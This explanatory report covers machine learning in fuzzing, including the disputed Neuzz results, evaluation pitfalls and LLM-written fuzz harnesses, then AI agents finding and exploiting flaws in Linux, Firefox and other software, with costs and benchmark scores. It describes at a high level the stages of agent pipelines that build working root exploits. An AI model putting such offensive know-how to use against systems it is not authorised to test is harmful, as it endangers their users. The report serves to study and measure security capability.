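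## How does machine learning steer fuzzing, and does it find bugs sooner?

A fuzzer's reports need less checking than a classifier's alerts, because each crash comes with the input that caused it. Most of the time spent on fuzzing goes into running millions of inputs that trigger nothing of interest and writing the harness that connects the fuzzer to the code. Researchers have used machine learning to shorten both jobs. Some reported gains are very large, but one of the best known fell from about threefold to about 10% when another team measured it.

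### The fuzzing loop

Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, reduce most modern fuzzers to one algorithm. For the photo viewer it would go like this:

1. Collect a few ordinary photo files to use as seeds. The collection is the corpus.
2. Choose a seed from the corpus.
3. Mutate it, for example by flipping some bits or overwriting a few bytes.
4. Run the viewer on the result and record which parts of the code ran.
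5. If the viewer crashed, save the file and report it. If the file reached code that no earlier file had reached, add it to the corpus.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the time is up.

Step 5 makes the fuzzer coverage-guided. Suppose the viewer rejects any file that doesn't begin with the right four bytes. Random guessing would need about 4 billion tries. But if the viewer checks one byte at a time, each correct byte makes it run a little more code, so the fuzzer keeps that file and builds on it. Once the fuzzer is changing the right byte, finding the correct value takes about 256 tries. If the viewer compares all four bytes in a single step, a partly correct guess runs no new code, and the fuzzer may get stuck.

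Fuzzers usually measure coverage in edges, where an edge is a jump from one block of instructions to another. Researchers usually compare other fuzzers with AFL, a free fuzzer that measures coverage this way.

### Where learning can help

A fuzzer can learn which seeds to choose by treating them like slot machines with unknown odds. It mostly picks seeds that have recently led to new code, but occasionally tries the others. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, and *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* applies it to choosing seeds. A fuzzer can use the same method to learn which kinds of mutation work best on a given program.

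Bandit methods can take little compute, which matters because deciding what to do next leaves less time for testing. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, cite an earlier result that even the most effective technique does worse than blind random testing if it spends too long on each input. Many programs can process more than 1,000 inputs a second. If a language model took one second to write an input, then to match random testing, that input would have to be 1,000 times as likely to find something.

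To avoid this, the language model can write a generator, a short program that produces inputs. A generator for the photo viewer could write a valid header, then a caption of random length, then a length number that may or may not match the caption. The model writes the generator once, and the generator then runs at full speed. Its files also get past the viewer's initial checks, which reject most random files.

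Language models can also write the harness, which is built before the fuzzing loop begins and determines which code the loop can reach.

### Neuzz and its gradients

In *NEUZZ*, She, Pei and colleagues (2018) used a neural network to decide which bytes of a seed to change. They treated fuzzing as a search for inputs that cover as much code as possible. Engineers solve many search problems by following a slope uphill, but a program has no useful slope. Suppose the viewer takes a certain branch only if the caption length is above 40. Changing the length from 10 to 11 or from 11 to 12 makes no difference, but at 41 the behaviour switches abruptly.

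A neural network can approximate the program with a smooth function. Neuzz first runs AFL to collect inputs and record which edges the program took on each one. The network learns to predict those edges from the input's bytes, padded to a fixed length. Because the network's output changes gradually as the bytes change, Neuzz can calculate the gradient ∂e/∂b, the rate at which the prediction for edge e changes with byte b. For the branch above, the gradient should be large for the bytes that hold the caption length and close to zero for the bytes that hold the picture.

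Neuzz ranks a seed's bytes by gradient, then tries many new values for the highest-ranked bytes and fewer for the rest. If the seed sends the program down one side of a branch, changing the bytes that branch depends on may send it down the other. Neuzz adds new inputs to the corpus and retrains the network on a condensed mixture of old and new data so that the network retains what it learned earlier.

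She et al. reported that Neuzz covered three times as many edges as ten other fuzzers in 24-hour runs on ten programs. It also found 31 previously unknown bugs that the others missed.

### What happened when others ran it again

*Evaluating and Improving Neural Program-Smoothing-based Fuzzing* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested Neuzz on 28 programs, including nine of the original ten, with five runs each. On average, Neuzz covered 10.5% more edges than AFL (22,395 versus 20,265). The results varied widely between programs.

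The counting method may explain part of the difference. The original Neuzz paper counted entries in one of AFL's internal records, which doesn't match the number of edges AFL uses to decide whether an input is interesting. On the program bison, AFL's coverage was 10,374 by the usual count and 308 by the Neuzz count.

In *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023) ran a much larger test, running each fuzzer 30 times on each of 23 programs. This took more than 11 years of processor time and 5.5 years of graphics processor (GPU) time. They concluded that the original performance claims did not hold and that standard fuzzers almost always beat the neural ones. Their own version, Neuzz++, fixes practical problems in the older code and did better than the original, but it still usually lost to the standard fuzzers.

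Nicolae and colleagues blame limitations in the method, the code, and the earlier experiments. The method's limitation is the hardest to fix. Wu and colleagues explain that the network learns only about edges that some input has already taken. It can suggest how to leave a known path, but it has no information about the code beyond the next unexplored branch. It also has little to learn from edges that only a handful of inputs have taken, which are often the ones a fuzzer most needs to explore. As for the experiments, ten programs is a small sample, and a neural fuzzer uses a GPU that AFL doesn't need, so equal running times don't mean equal computing resources.

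In *When Revisiting is Wrong!* (2024), Neuzz's inventors, She, Pei and colleagues, call the replication's main conclusion "entirely wrong" and list four errors: a fault in how the test program starts up, a crash, a mistake in collecting the training data, and another in collecting the results. They add that the training data was noisy. Neuzz beat AFL in their corrected rerun, but the rerun covered only four programs, with five runs each, and left out AFL++, AFL's improved successor.

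If the alleged errors are real, the big replication understates Neuzz's performance, perhaps badly. But those errors can't explain the result of Wu and colleagues, who used a separate setup and had no obvious reason to make Neuzz look bad, since they went on to build an improved version of it. Neuzz may well be somewhat better than AFL, but a threefold advantage looks very unlikely, and the rerun is no evidence that Neuzz beats a modern fuzzer.

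### What a fair comparison needs

Disputes like this are hard to settle partly because fuzzing is random, so a single run of each fuzzer can favor the worse one. Klees and colleagues compared AFL with AFLFast, a newer fuzzer, over more than 50,000 hours of processor time. In one run on the program nm, AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs, while one AFLFast run found around 800. Over 30 runs, however, the medians were 400 for AFL and nearly 1,250 for AFLFast.

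Running time also affects how the fuzzers compare. On gif2png, an image converter, AFL had found no crashes after 13 hours, while AFLFast had found nearly 40. After 24 hours, AFL had found 39 and AFLFast 52. The choice of seeds matters too. On nm, AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashing inputs when it started with an empty file but only 24 when it started with a small real one, about the same as AFL's 23. Klees and colleagues therefore recommend many runs of at least 24 hours with several sets of seeds, a statistical test, and a count of actual bugs. All 32 published papers they examined fell short in some respect.

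Publishing these recommendations did not have much effect. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) lists a number of later studies, none of which ran 30 trials. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, examined 150 papers that leading conferences published from 2018 to 2023:

| Good practice | What the 150 papers did |
|---|---|
| At least ten trials | 55% used fewer in at least one experiment |
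| A statistical test | 63% had none |
| A measure of uncertainty, such as a range | 73% gave none |
| The same computing resources for each fuzzer | 74% complied, 5% did not, and 15% were unclear |
| Comparison with the relevant rivals | 23% left out an important rival or the fuzzer they had built on |

Some papers that did run a statistical test had too few trials for it to work. The usual choice is the Mann–Whitney U test, which uses only the order of the results, not their size. Schloegel and colleagues give the example of one fuzzer that covers 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 edges in three runs and another that covers 1,205, 1,207 and 1,208. The second is plainly better, but six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of those the groups separate completely. Chance alone would therefore produce such a clean result 10% of the time. Because that is above the usual 5%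 limit, no difference can pass the test with three runs each, however large it is.

Unequal resources are less common but matter especially for machine learning. Eight of the papers gave one fuzzer more resources than another, and four of these gave the new fuzzer extra time to prepare before the timed run. A fuzzer that trains a network for two hours and then runs for 24 has used 26 hours, plus any GPU resources.

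Most papers (77%) measure code coverage, because it is easy to count and bugs are rare. A fuzzer can't trigger a bug in code it never runs, but running the code isn't always enough to trigger the bug. In the photo viewer, a file with a ten-byte caption runs the faulty copying line without causing an error, and the line then counts as covered. Only a caption of more than 64 bytes exposes the flaw. Klees and colleagues suspect that the correlation between coverage and bugs may be weak. Schloegel and colleagues call it strong, but still want fuzzers judged by the bugs they find.

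Crash counts can overstate the number of bugs a fuzzer finds. Fuzzers produce many crashing inputs for the same bug, so researchers use automatic rules to pick out the "unique" ones. Klees and colleagues checked such a rule on a program called cxxfilt by applying later repairs one at a time and seeing which crashes stopped. Nine repairs stopped all 57,142 "unique" crashes. Schloegel and colleagues found a similar problem with MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for memory exhaustion. On three programs, it reported far more unique crashes than AFL, but it found three bugs while AFL found four.

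Many papers instead list the CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) they obtained. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 of them. Developers had fixed or at least acknowledged 43% and ignored 20%. Another 11% were invalid, and the details of the rest were still secret. Collections of known bugs such as Magma avoid most of these difficulties, but only 4% of the papers used Magma. Only 13% measured how long a fuzzer takes to expose a bug, which is what "finding bugs sooner" means.

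### Why twice the speed finds few extra bugs

Even a sound measurement of speed is easy to misread. Böhme and Falk found that a fuzzer with twice the machines finds the same bugs in half the time, but that it needs exponentially more machines to find more bugs in a given time. Each additional bug might require doubling the number of machines again.

The reason is that bugs differ enormously in how hard they are to hit. Let pᵢ be the chance that one random input triggers bug i. The chance that n inputs all miss it is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected number of bugs found after n inputs is

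S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over all the bugs in the program. Suppose one machine needs an hour on average to hit the easiest bug, two hours for the next, four for the one after that, and so on, doubling each time. The formula then gives these results:

| Machines | Average number of bugs found in 8 hours | Time to find as many as one machine finds in 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 8 hours |
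| 2 | 5.3 | 4 hours |
| 4 | 6.3 | 2 hours |
| 32 | 9.3 | 15 minutes |

Doubling a fuzzer's speed has the same effect as adding a second machine. Its maker can truthfully say it finds the same bugs in half the time, but a user who runs it for the same eight hours gets one extra bug. After a long campaign that had already found 20 bugs, doubling the speed would still add just one.

By the same arithmetic, a small gain in results can mean a large gain in speed. In the example, finding 5.3 bugs where a rival finds 4.3 is only a 23% improvement, but the rival would need twice as long to catch up. Neuzz's 10.5% advantage in edges might likewise mean that AFL needs many more hours to reach the same coverage. Böhme and Falk therefore recommend comparing fuzzers by the time they take to find the same bugs or cover the same code.

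Their evidence comes from more than four years of processor time on almost 300 programs, with two fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer. They simulated hundreds of machines by taking records from single machines and dividing every time by the number of machines, assuming that the machines would share discoveries instantly and without overhead. This method guarantees that doubling the machines halves the time, and real machines would do worse. The slow growth in new bugs is a genuine finding, because it depends on how rare the remaining bugs are. In some programs, growth was even slower than the rule predicts. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more in 45 minutes than eight did.

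The rule describes a fuzzer that does the same thing faster. A better method can change the chance of hitting each bug, as several practitioners pointed out to Böhme and Falk. A generator that writes valid photo files may hit in an hour a bug that would otherwise take a year. At the other extreme, a harness that never calls the faulty function has no chance of hitting the bug, however many machines run it.

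### Language models that write harnesses

Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes more than 1,200 open-source projects, but in many of them the harnesses reach only part of the code. Google's *AI-Powered Fuzzing* (2023) describes a first attempt to have a language model write more harnesses. One new harness rediscovered a known vulnerability in OpenSSL, the encryption library, in code that fuzzing had not reached before.

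Another harness covered most of tinyxml2, a small library for reading XML files. According to SecurityWeek, Google's engineers estimated that reaching this coverage by hand would have taken at least a day, and that doing the same for every OSS-Fuzz project would take several years. At one working day each, 1,200 projects would take nearly five years. But the estimate covers only writing harnesses, not finding bugs, and nobody timed a person doing the work.

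Google then built a system, OSS-Fuzz-Gen, that imitates more of a developer's routine. The language model drafts a harness and corrects it until it compiles. It runs the harness briefly and fixes obvious mistakes, such as a crash that the harness itself causes, then runs it for longer and works out what caused any crashes. Google also gives the model definitions, cross-references and existing tests from the project to keep it from inventing details. Some systems built for security competitions go further and run agents alongside the fuzzers.

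In a January 2024 experiment, the system produced useful harnesses for 160 of 297 projects. In November, Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reported 26 new vulnerabilities, as well as more than 370,000 newly covered lines of code across 272 C and C++ projects. The most important vulnerability was in OpenSSL and had probably gone unnoticed for two decades.

Google's largest coverage gain, about 7,000%, is so large partly because the project's old harnesses covered just 77 lines. The new ones covered 5,434. Google's *A Framework for Fuzz Target Generation and Evaluation*, the page for OSS-Fuzz-Gen, also warns that new harnesses may add code to the build, which can inflate the percentages.

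The 26 bugs are better evidence, because the projects that contained them had already been through hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing, by which point additional machine time finds very little. The number is still small compared with the more than 11,000 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz has helped to fix in eight years. One bug was in a function of the cJSON library that already had a human-written harness. Google explains that the same lines of code can behave differently under different settings, so a second harness may find what the first one missed.

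Turning most of these bugs into exploits would still take more work. Of the 30 listed on the project page, 19 are reads past the end of a piece of memory, which usually let an attacker read data they shouldn't have access to, at most.

Neither the 2024 report nor the project page gives the time to find each bug or the cost of the model calls, so readers can't calculate a speedup. The models the page lists, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are long out of date, and current ones would probably produce working harnesses for more projects.

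A fair test would give the ordinary fuzzer extra machine time that costs as much as the model calls. Suppose a new harness costs $20 in model calls and a processor costs 5 cents an hour. The same $20 would buy 400 more hours with the old harness. If each doubling of total running time finds one more bug, as in the earlier example, those hours would find about 0.003 bugs on a project that has already been fuzzed for 200,000 hours, and a new harness that found even one would be far better value. The same 400 hours would find more than two bugs on a project that has been fuzzed for only 100 hours.

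## What have AI agents found in widely used software, and at what cost?

An AI agent can read a program's code, as a classifier does, and run the program, as a fuzzer does. It reads a file, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to test the guess. During 2026, companies used agents to find hundreds of flaws at a time in the Linux kernel and in Firefox. The published costs range from a few dollars to a few thousand per flaw, but they cover only the use of the model, not the work of checking and fixing each flaw.

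### How agents search a program

In 2025 a language model could already find a serious flaw without being an agent. Heelan, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, describes finding an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server with OpenAI's o3 model and no tools at all. Heelan was already auditing that server, so a person had chosen where to look. Agents have since taken over that choice and most of the steps that follow it. A typical pipeline would handle the photo viewer like this:

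1. One agent skims the whole program and picks the files that deserve a close look, such as the one that reads captions.
2. Another agent reads that file and proposes a flaw, namely that nothing checks the caption's length.
3. It builds a test, in this case a photo with a 5,000-byte caption.
4. It runs the viewer on the photo, usually with a sanitizer, and drops the idea if nothing goes wrong.
5. A further agent compares the surviving reports and merges those that describe the same mistake.
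6. It grades how serious each flaw is, sometimes by trying to write an exploit.
7. It drafts a patch for a person to review.

Anthropic used a simpler pipeline, which Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. The model first rates every file in a project from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5. Starting with the highest-rated files, separate agents each get one file and a one-paragraph instruction to find a vulnerability. Giving each agent its own file keeps hundreds of them from reporting the same bug. A final agent reads every report and judges whether the flaw is real and matters to more than a handful of users.

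Step 4 makes the biggest difference to accuracy. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's team sent Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and all were real. But Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory flaws, partly because sanitizers make them easy to confirm. Reports of other kinds of flaw might be less accurate.

### The Linux kernel run

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system and has full control of the machine. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents searched it for local privilege-escalation flaws, which let someone with an ordinary account gain that control, known as root access. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published that November, reports that the agents found 948 of these flaws at a cost of $1.2 million.

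*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes the stages. Scout agents picked out promising parts of the code, and analyst agents searched those parts for suspicious logic. Triage agents tried to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer). Exploit agents then tried to gain root access despite the kernel's modern mitigations, and the system drafted patches for people to review.

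Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the number that survived each stage. The exact bill, according to Amprazis (2026), in *Η AI εντόπισε 948 ευπάθειες στο Linux μέσα σε μόλις 30 ώρες*, a Greek news report, was $1,213,430. The cost per flaw depends heavily on which stage one divides by:

| What one counts | Number | Total cost divided by the number |
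|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 | $526 |
| Flaws reproduced in a virtual machine | 1,724 | $704 |
| Working exploits | 1,169 | $1,038 |
| Distinct privilege-escalation flaws | 948 | $1,280 |
| Flaws with a fix in the kernel after ten days | 61 | $19,892 |

About a quarter of the suspected flaws failed the first check. Nearly a fifth of the working exploits used the same flaw as another exploit, so counting exploits would have overstated the number of flaws.

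The usual figure of about $1,280 is better than many in this field because it includes the money spent on candidates that came to nothing. But it covers only model use, leaving out any trial runs and the salaries of the people who designed the pipeline and reviewed its output. It also depends on OpenAI's own price for a model the company had not yet released (Kovacs, 2026, *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*), so nobody else could have bought the same run that month.

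The largest cost left out is probably the maintainers' time. If checking and repairing each flaw took one working day, 948 flaws would take one person about four years. A day of an experienced kernel developer's time might cost about half as much as the model did, or more.

Maintainers had confirmed only a small part of the 948 by the time OpenAI published. After ten days of running and analysis, 61 flaws had been fixed in the kernel, patches were being prepared for 43, and 299 were under public discussion. If those groups don't overlap, 545 flaws had no visible response. OpenAI had sent the kernel developers only 304 reports, the most critical ones, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), so the developers had not ignored or rejected the rest. The 61 fixed flaws include some that kernel developers dealt with independently.

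A merged fix is good evidence that the maintainers consider a flaw real, but the lack of one after ten days means very little. Meanwhile, the exploits are strong evidence because they worked on a standard Linux system with its protections on, which is much harder than causing a crash. The maintainers can still judge whether each proposed patch is right and whether the flaw affects the systems people use.

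Amprazis puts the run at about 30 hours, or one flaw every two minutes on average. Many agents were working at once, so this average doesn't show how long it takes to find a single flaw.

Amprazis also reports that the findings would have been worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million in bug bounties, the rewards organisations pay for reports of flaws. That is roughly $20,000 to $70,000 per flaw, or 16 to 55 times the cost of the model. These figures don't show a saving over human labour, because nobody has measured how many hours people would need to find the same 948 flaws. Bounties are also priced for rare reports, and would surely fall if a thousand arrived at once.

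OpenAI's earlier run, in July, is a more useful baseline. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol found and exploited 166 distinct flaws for $513,690, or about $3,095 each. According to InternetUA, the two runs used the same harness (the software around the model). The October run found 5.7 times as many flaws at 2.4 times the cost, in a kernel that had since received three months of fixes.

The cost per flaw fell by a factor of 2.4, which may understate the improvement. Searches usually find the easy flaws first, so the October run probably found fewer flaws per dollar in its last $700,000 of spending than in its first $500,000. A comparison at equal budgets would show whether the figure is too low.

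### A test with planted flaws

Nobody knows how many such flaws the kernel contains, so 948 could be most of them or a small fraction. To avoid this problem, DARPA, the US military's research agency, planted flaws in real open-source projects for the 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge contest. Seven teams entered automated systems that had to find and patch the flaws without human help.

The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. Published counts of the planted flaws differ (63 or 70), so the systems found 86% or 77% of them and patched 68% or 61%. DARPA reported that the systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and that the average task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of them.

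This is the best-controlled test of discovery so far, because the organisers had no stake in any one system and could count the flaws the systems missed. The seven systems found 54 flaws between them, and the winner, Team Atlanta, found 43. Running only the winning system would therefore have cost less but found fewer flaws. The $152 is the cost per task, including tasks where the system found nothing, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's $1,280 per exploited flaw.

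Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Whoever plants a flaw has to make sure some input will trigger it, while real code has many suspicious places that no input can reach. But the models in that final are more than a year out of date, and current ones would very likely do better.

### Firefox and other widely used programs

Google's security researchers and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, built Big Sleep, one of the first agents to find a flaw in widely used software. In 2024 it found a memory flaw in SQLite, a database library built into most phones and browsers, before the faulty code reached an official release. By August 2025, Google had announced 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found in open-source software. A human expert checked each report before it went out. Google didn't give the cost of finding these flaws, so it can't be compared with the cost of later results.

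AI agents have since searched Firefox several times. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Anthropic reported 112 bugs in total, all of them real, so about four in five were not security flaws. In April, Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview (Harvey, 2026, *Claude Mythos Discovers 271 Security Bugs in Firefox*). In November, OpenAI announced another 81 (The Hacker News, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws*). InternetUA adds that all 81 were high-severity, and that OpenAI's new model also found 30 known bugs to be more serious than previously thought.

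Some of the twelvefold rise, from 22 flaws to 271 in a few months, must come from better AI, but the searches also differed in length, budget and the number of people helping. The 81 flaws found later suggest that the Mythos Preview search missed many, although programmers may have added some of them after that search.

Carlini and colleagues give a cleaner comparison between models by running each one once on the same set of about 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data comes in, in roughly a thousand open-source projects from Google's OSS-Fuzz collection. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each produced about 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest grades. Mythos Preview produced 595, a little more than twice as many. The gap was larger for severe crashes, which are closer to exploits.

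Their costs for single programs depend heavily on whether failed runs are counted. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw lets an attacker crash the machine over a network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost almost $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. If there were about 40 findings, the average cost was around $500 each.

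In FFmpeg, which plays and converts video, several hundred runs cost about $10,000 and found several flaws, one of them 16 years old. Fuzzers had tested that code heavily for years. Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily turn the 16-year-old flaw into a working exploit, whereas all 948 of OpenAI's findings gave root access. The lower cost per finding in OpenBSD therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic's search was more efficient.

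Anthropic announced these results in April 2026 together with Project Glasswing, a programme that gives Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers so that they can fix their software first. By then, Anthropic's own testing had found thousands more flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity. Human contractors had reviewed 198 reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

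From this, Carlini and colleagues estimate that over a thousand of the remaining flaws are critical. The estimate assumes that the 198 are typical of the rest. They may not be, because Anthropic sends reports of the most severe flaws to the contractors first, and a flaw that looks very severe may be easier to grade than a borderline one.

Outsiders could check very little of this in April, since maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws. As a partial remedy, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of some of the secret documents. A hash is a short code calculated from the full text, so once a document comes out, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody has altered the text since April. The hash can't confirm that the flaw was as serious as Anthropic thought, which readers can judge only from the document itself.

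### More flaws, or the same flaw sooner?

Almost all of these results concern how many flaws the agents found. They can't be turned into a speedup, because the number of hours that experts spent searching for the same flaws is unknown. Comparing an agent's one night of work with the 27 years that a flaw went unnoticed would be misleading, since nobody spent 27 years looking for it and most of the people who read the code in that time were probably doing something else.

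*Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports a talk in which Carlini described several remotely exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel. "I have never found one of these in my life ..." Carlini said. Going from none to several is a real change in what one researcher can do, but here too a speedup can't be calculated, because Carlini had no earlier success to compare against.

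*The falling cost of a hack*, from Theori's security product Xint, comes close to measuring a speedup. It describes a test of seven publicly available models on the same critical flaw in Chrome's V8 engine. The flaw was not in the models' training data. In May 2026, the best model worked for 25 hours at a cost of $350 and didn't find it. In July, a model found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

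Dividing 25 hours by 13 minutes gives a speedup of about 115, but the 25-hour attempt failed, so the true ratio is unknown. The drop in cost from $43 to $4.24 is a more reliable comparison because both searches succeeded. A tenfold drop in two months would be remarkable if it held generally.

A test on one flaw can't establish that the drop applies to others. A lucky run can be far from the average, as the OpenBSD search shows, and a model may happen to be good at one kind of mistake. Theori also chose the flaw, and it sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Repeating the test with 50 flaws and 20 attempts on each would show how much of the drop is general.

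The published totals are also hard to add up because different searches find the same flaws. TechSpot (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped find more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Some of these may well be among OpenAI's 948.

The overlap would be useful if someone published it. Suppose one search finds *a* flaws, an independent search finds *b*, and *m* of them are in both. If every flaw is equally easy to find, the second search should catch the same share of the first search's flaws as it does of all flaws. So *m*/*a* is about equal to *b*/*N*, where *N* is the total number, and

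N ≈ ab/m

Ecologists use this method to count fish. If one search finds 300 flaws, the other finds 200, and 60 appear in both, the estimated total is 1,000, of which the two searches have found 440. The true number would probably be higher, because similar models tend to find the same easy flaws, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

### The people who receive the reports

Unlike the reports Anthropic sent to Mozilla, some reports reach developers without anyone having checked them. The best-known case is curl, a small program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained through much of 2025 about long, confident reports of flaws that didn't exist, many of them apparently written by AI. Fewer than one in 20 of the security reports curl received that year described a real vulnerability. The project stopped paying bounties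 at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit bad reports.

At that rate, a maintainer who spends an hour on each report spends 20 hours for every real flaw, while the sender may have spent a few minutes. Searching with a model looks fast because the maintainer does most of the work.

But AI tools have also helped curl. In September 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a list of possible problems he had found with AI-based analysis tools, which led to about 50 fixes. Most of the fixes were for ordinary bugs, not vulnerabilities. Rogers had reviewed the results before sending them, and that seems to have mattered more than which tools he used.

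During 2026, maintainers began to receive too many valid reports as well as false ones. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a programme with the security company Trail of Bits in which engineers review findings before maintainers see them. It acknowledges that many maintainers already have more reports to sort through and no more time to do it. Anthropic also has contractors check its reports by hand, which helps to explain why so few of the flaws it found had been patched by April.

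Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, published a chart showing a rise in the number of CVEs fixed in each kernel release. *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), a Russian news report, reports an average of about 500 per release from Linux 6.9 to 6.19, more than 1,000 starting with Linux 7.0 and more than 1,500 in Linux 7.2. Kroah-Hartman joked that some random tools seemed to have become a little better at finding bugs in recent months.

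The threefold rise in fixes suggests that much of what AI tools find is worth repairing. It is weaker evidence that the flaws are dangerous, because kernel developers deliberately err on the side of caution, giving CVE numbers to many bugs that may never threaten anyone. The chart also doesn't separate flaws found by AI from those found by people.

Maintainers have had to change how they work. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes them as saying they are "completely overwhelmed". Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes the Linux distribution Ubuntu, moved to a two-week cycle for its stable updates.

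The kernel developers also changed their rules on secrecy. Normally, people report security flaws privately, and everyone involved keeps them secret until a fix is ready. Under the new rules, flaws found with AI go straight into the public process. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, attributes the change to AI tools finding the same bugs so quickly that secrecy only delays the fix. This is indirect evidence about speed, because developers who see the reports arrive now expect someone else to find the same flaw soon.

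Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that in November Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, suggested the worst of the surge in AI-prompted patches could be over. AI also does more of the repair work. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* notes that AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports in one release of BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users.

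But a person still has to review each patch, and a bad one can take longer to reject than to write. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that one reviewer gave up the job over time wasted on poor AI-written patches.

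## How often can AI agents turn a known flaw into a working exploit?

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reported that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 disclosed vulnerabilities. This 87% success rate was widely repeated in 2024. With so few vulnerabilities, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 60% to 98%, even if the 15 had been drawn at random. They weren't a random sample, and many were flaws in websites or web software, which an attacker can often exploit in a single step. The agent also depended on the public description of each flaw. Without it, the agent exploited only one of the 15 (7%).

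In May 2026, the best agent in *ExploitGym* exploited 17% of 898 flaws. This rate is lower than in earlier work, despite much better models, mainly because the targets are much harder.

### Why a crash is not enough

Many cybersecurity benchmarks count a crash as a success. CyberGym, one of the best known, contains 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. An agent gets the code and a description of the flaw, and passes if it writes a proof of concept that crashes the program. The best result in the original 2025 paper was a 20% success rate, according to Lee and Brumley.

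By August 2026, models from three companies scored almost the same on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger a crash. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives 84.5% for GLM-5.3, 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 (the successor to Mythos Preview) and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 were much further apart on ExploitBench, which grades how well models build exploits. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

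The same gap appears in Lee and Brumley's results. Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model, triggered 16 of their 41 flaws but built no exploit primitives in the main test.

Crash counts can overstate the number of flaws, as they can with fuzzers. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a company blog post, cites the CyberGym paper's finding that manual checks of 759 crashes confirmed only 9 zero-days.

CyberGym is still a reasonable test of whether an agent can reproduce a flaw, but it has little room left to separate the best models. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter article *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* describes the whole previous generation of cybersecurity benchmarks as saturated.

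### ExploitBench and the V8 sandbox

Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench to measure what an agent can do after a flaw causes a crash. The agent must attack ordinary release builds of V8 with the default mitigations on, including the V8 heap sandbox, which confines a script that has corrupted memory to a limited region of that memory. Google pays people $10,000 for the first working exploit of any of the benchmark's 41 flaws on a version of V8 in current use.

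A program grades every submission by running the agent's script three times, with memory arranged differently each time. To get credit for reading memory at an address of its choice, for example, the script must return a random number that the grader has just put there. The script must succeed all three times, so an agent can't pass by copying an address it saw earlier. An audit found 429 submissions that contained fixed addresses, and none earned credit.

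Each run lasts up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley chose turns over hours because some companies' servers respond much faster than others. A model counts as having a capability on a flaw if it demonstrated it in any of three runs. These are the numbers of flaws, out of 41, on which four of the nine models reached each level in the main test:

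| Capability | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the repaired code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Build primitives inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Build primitives that work outside it | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
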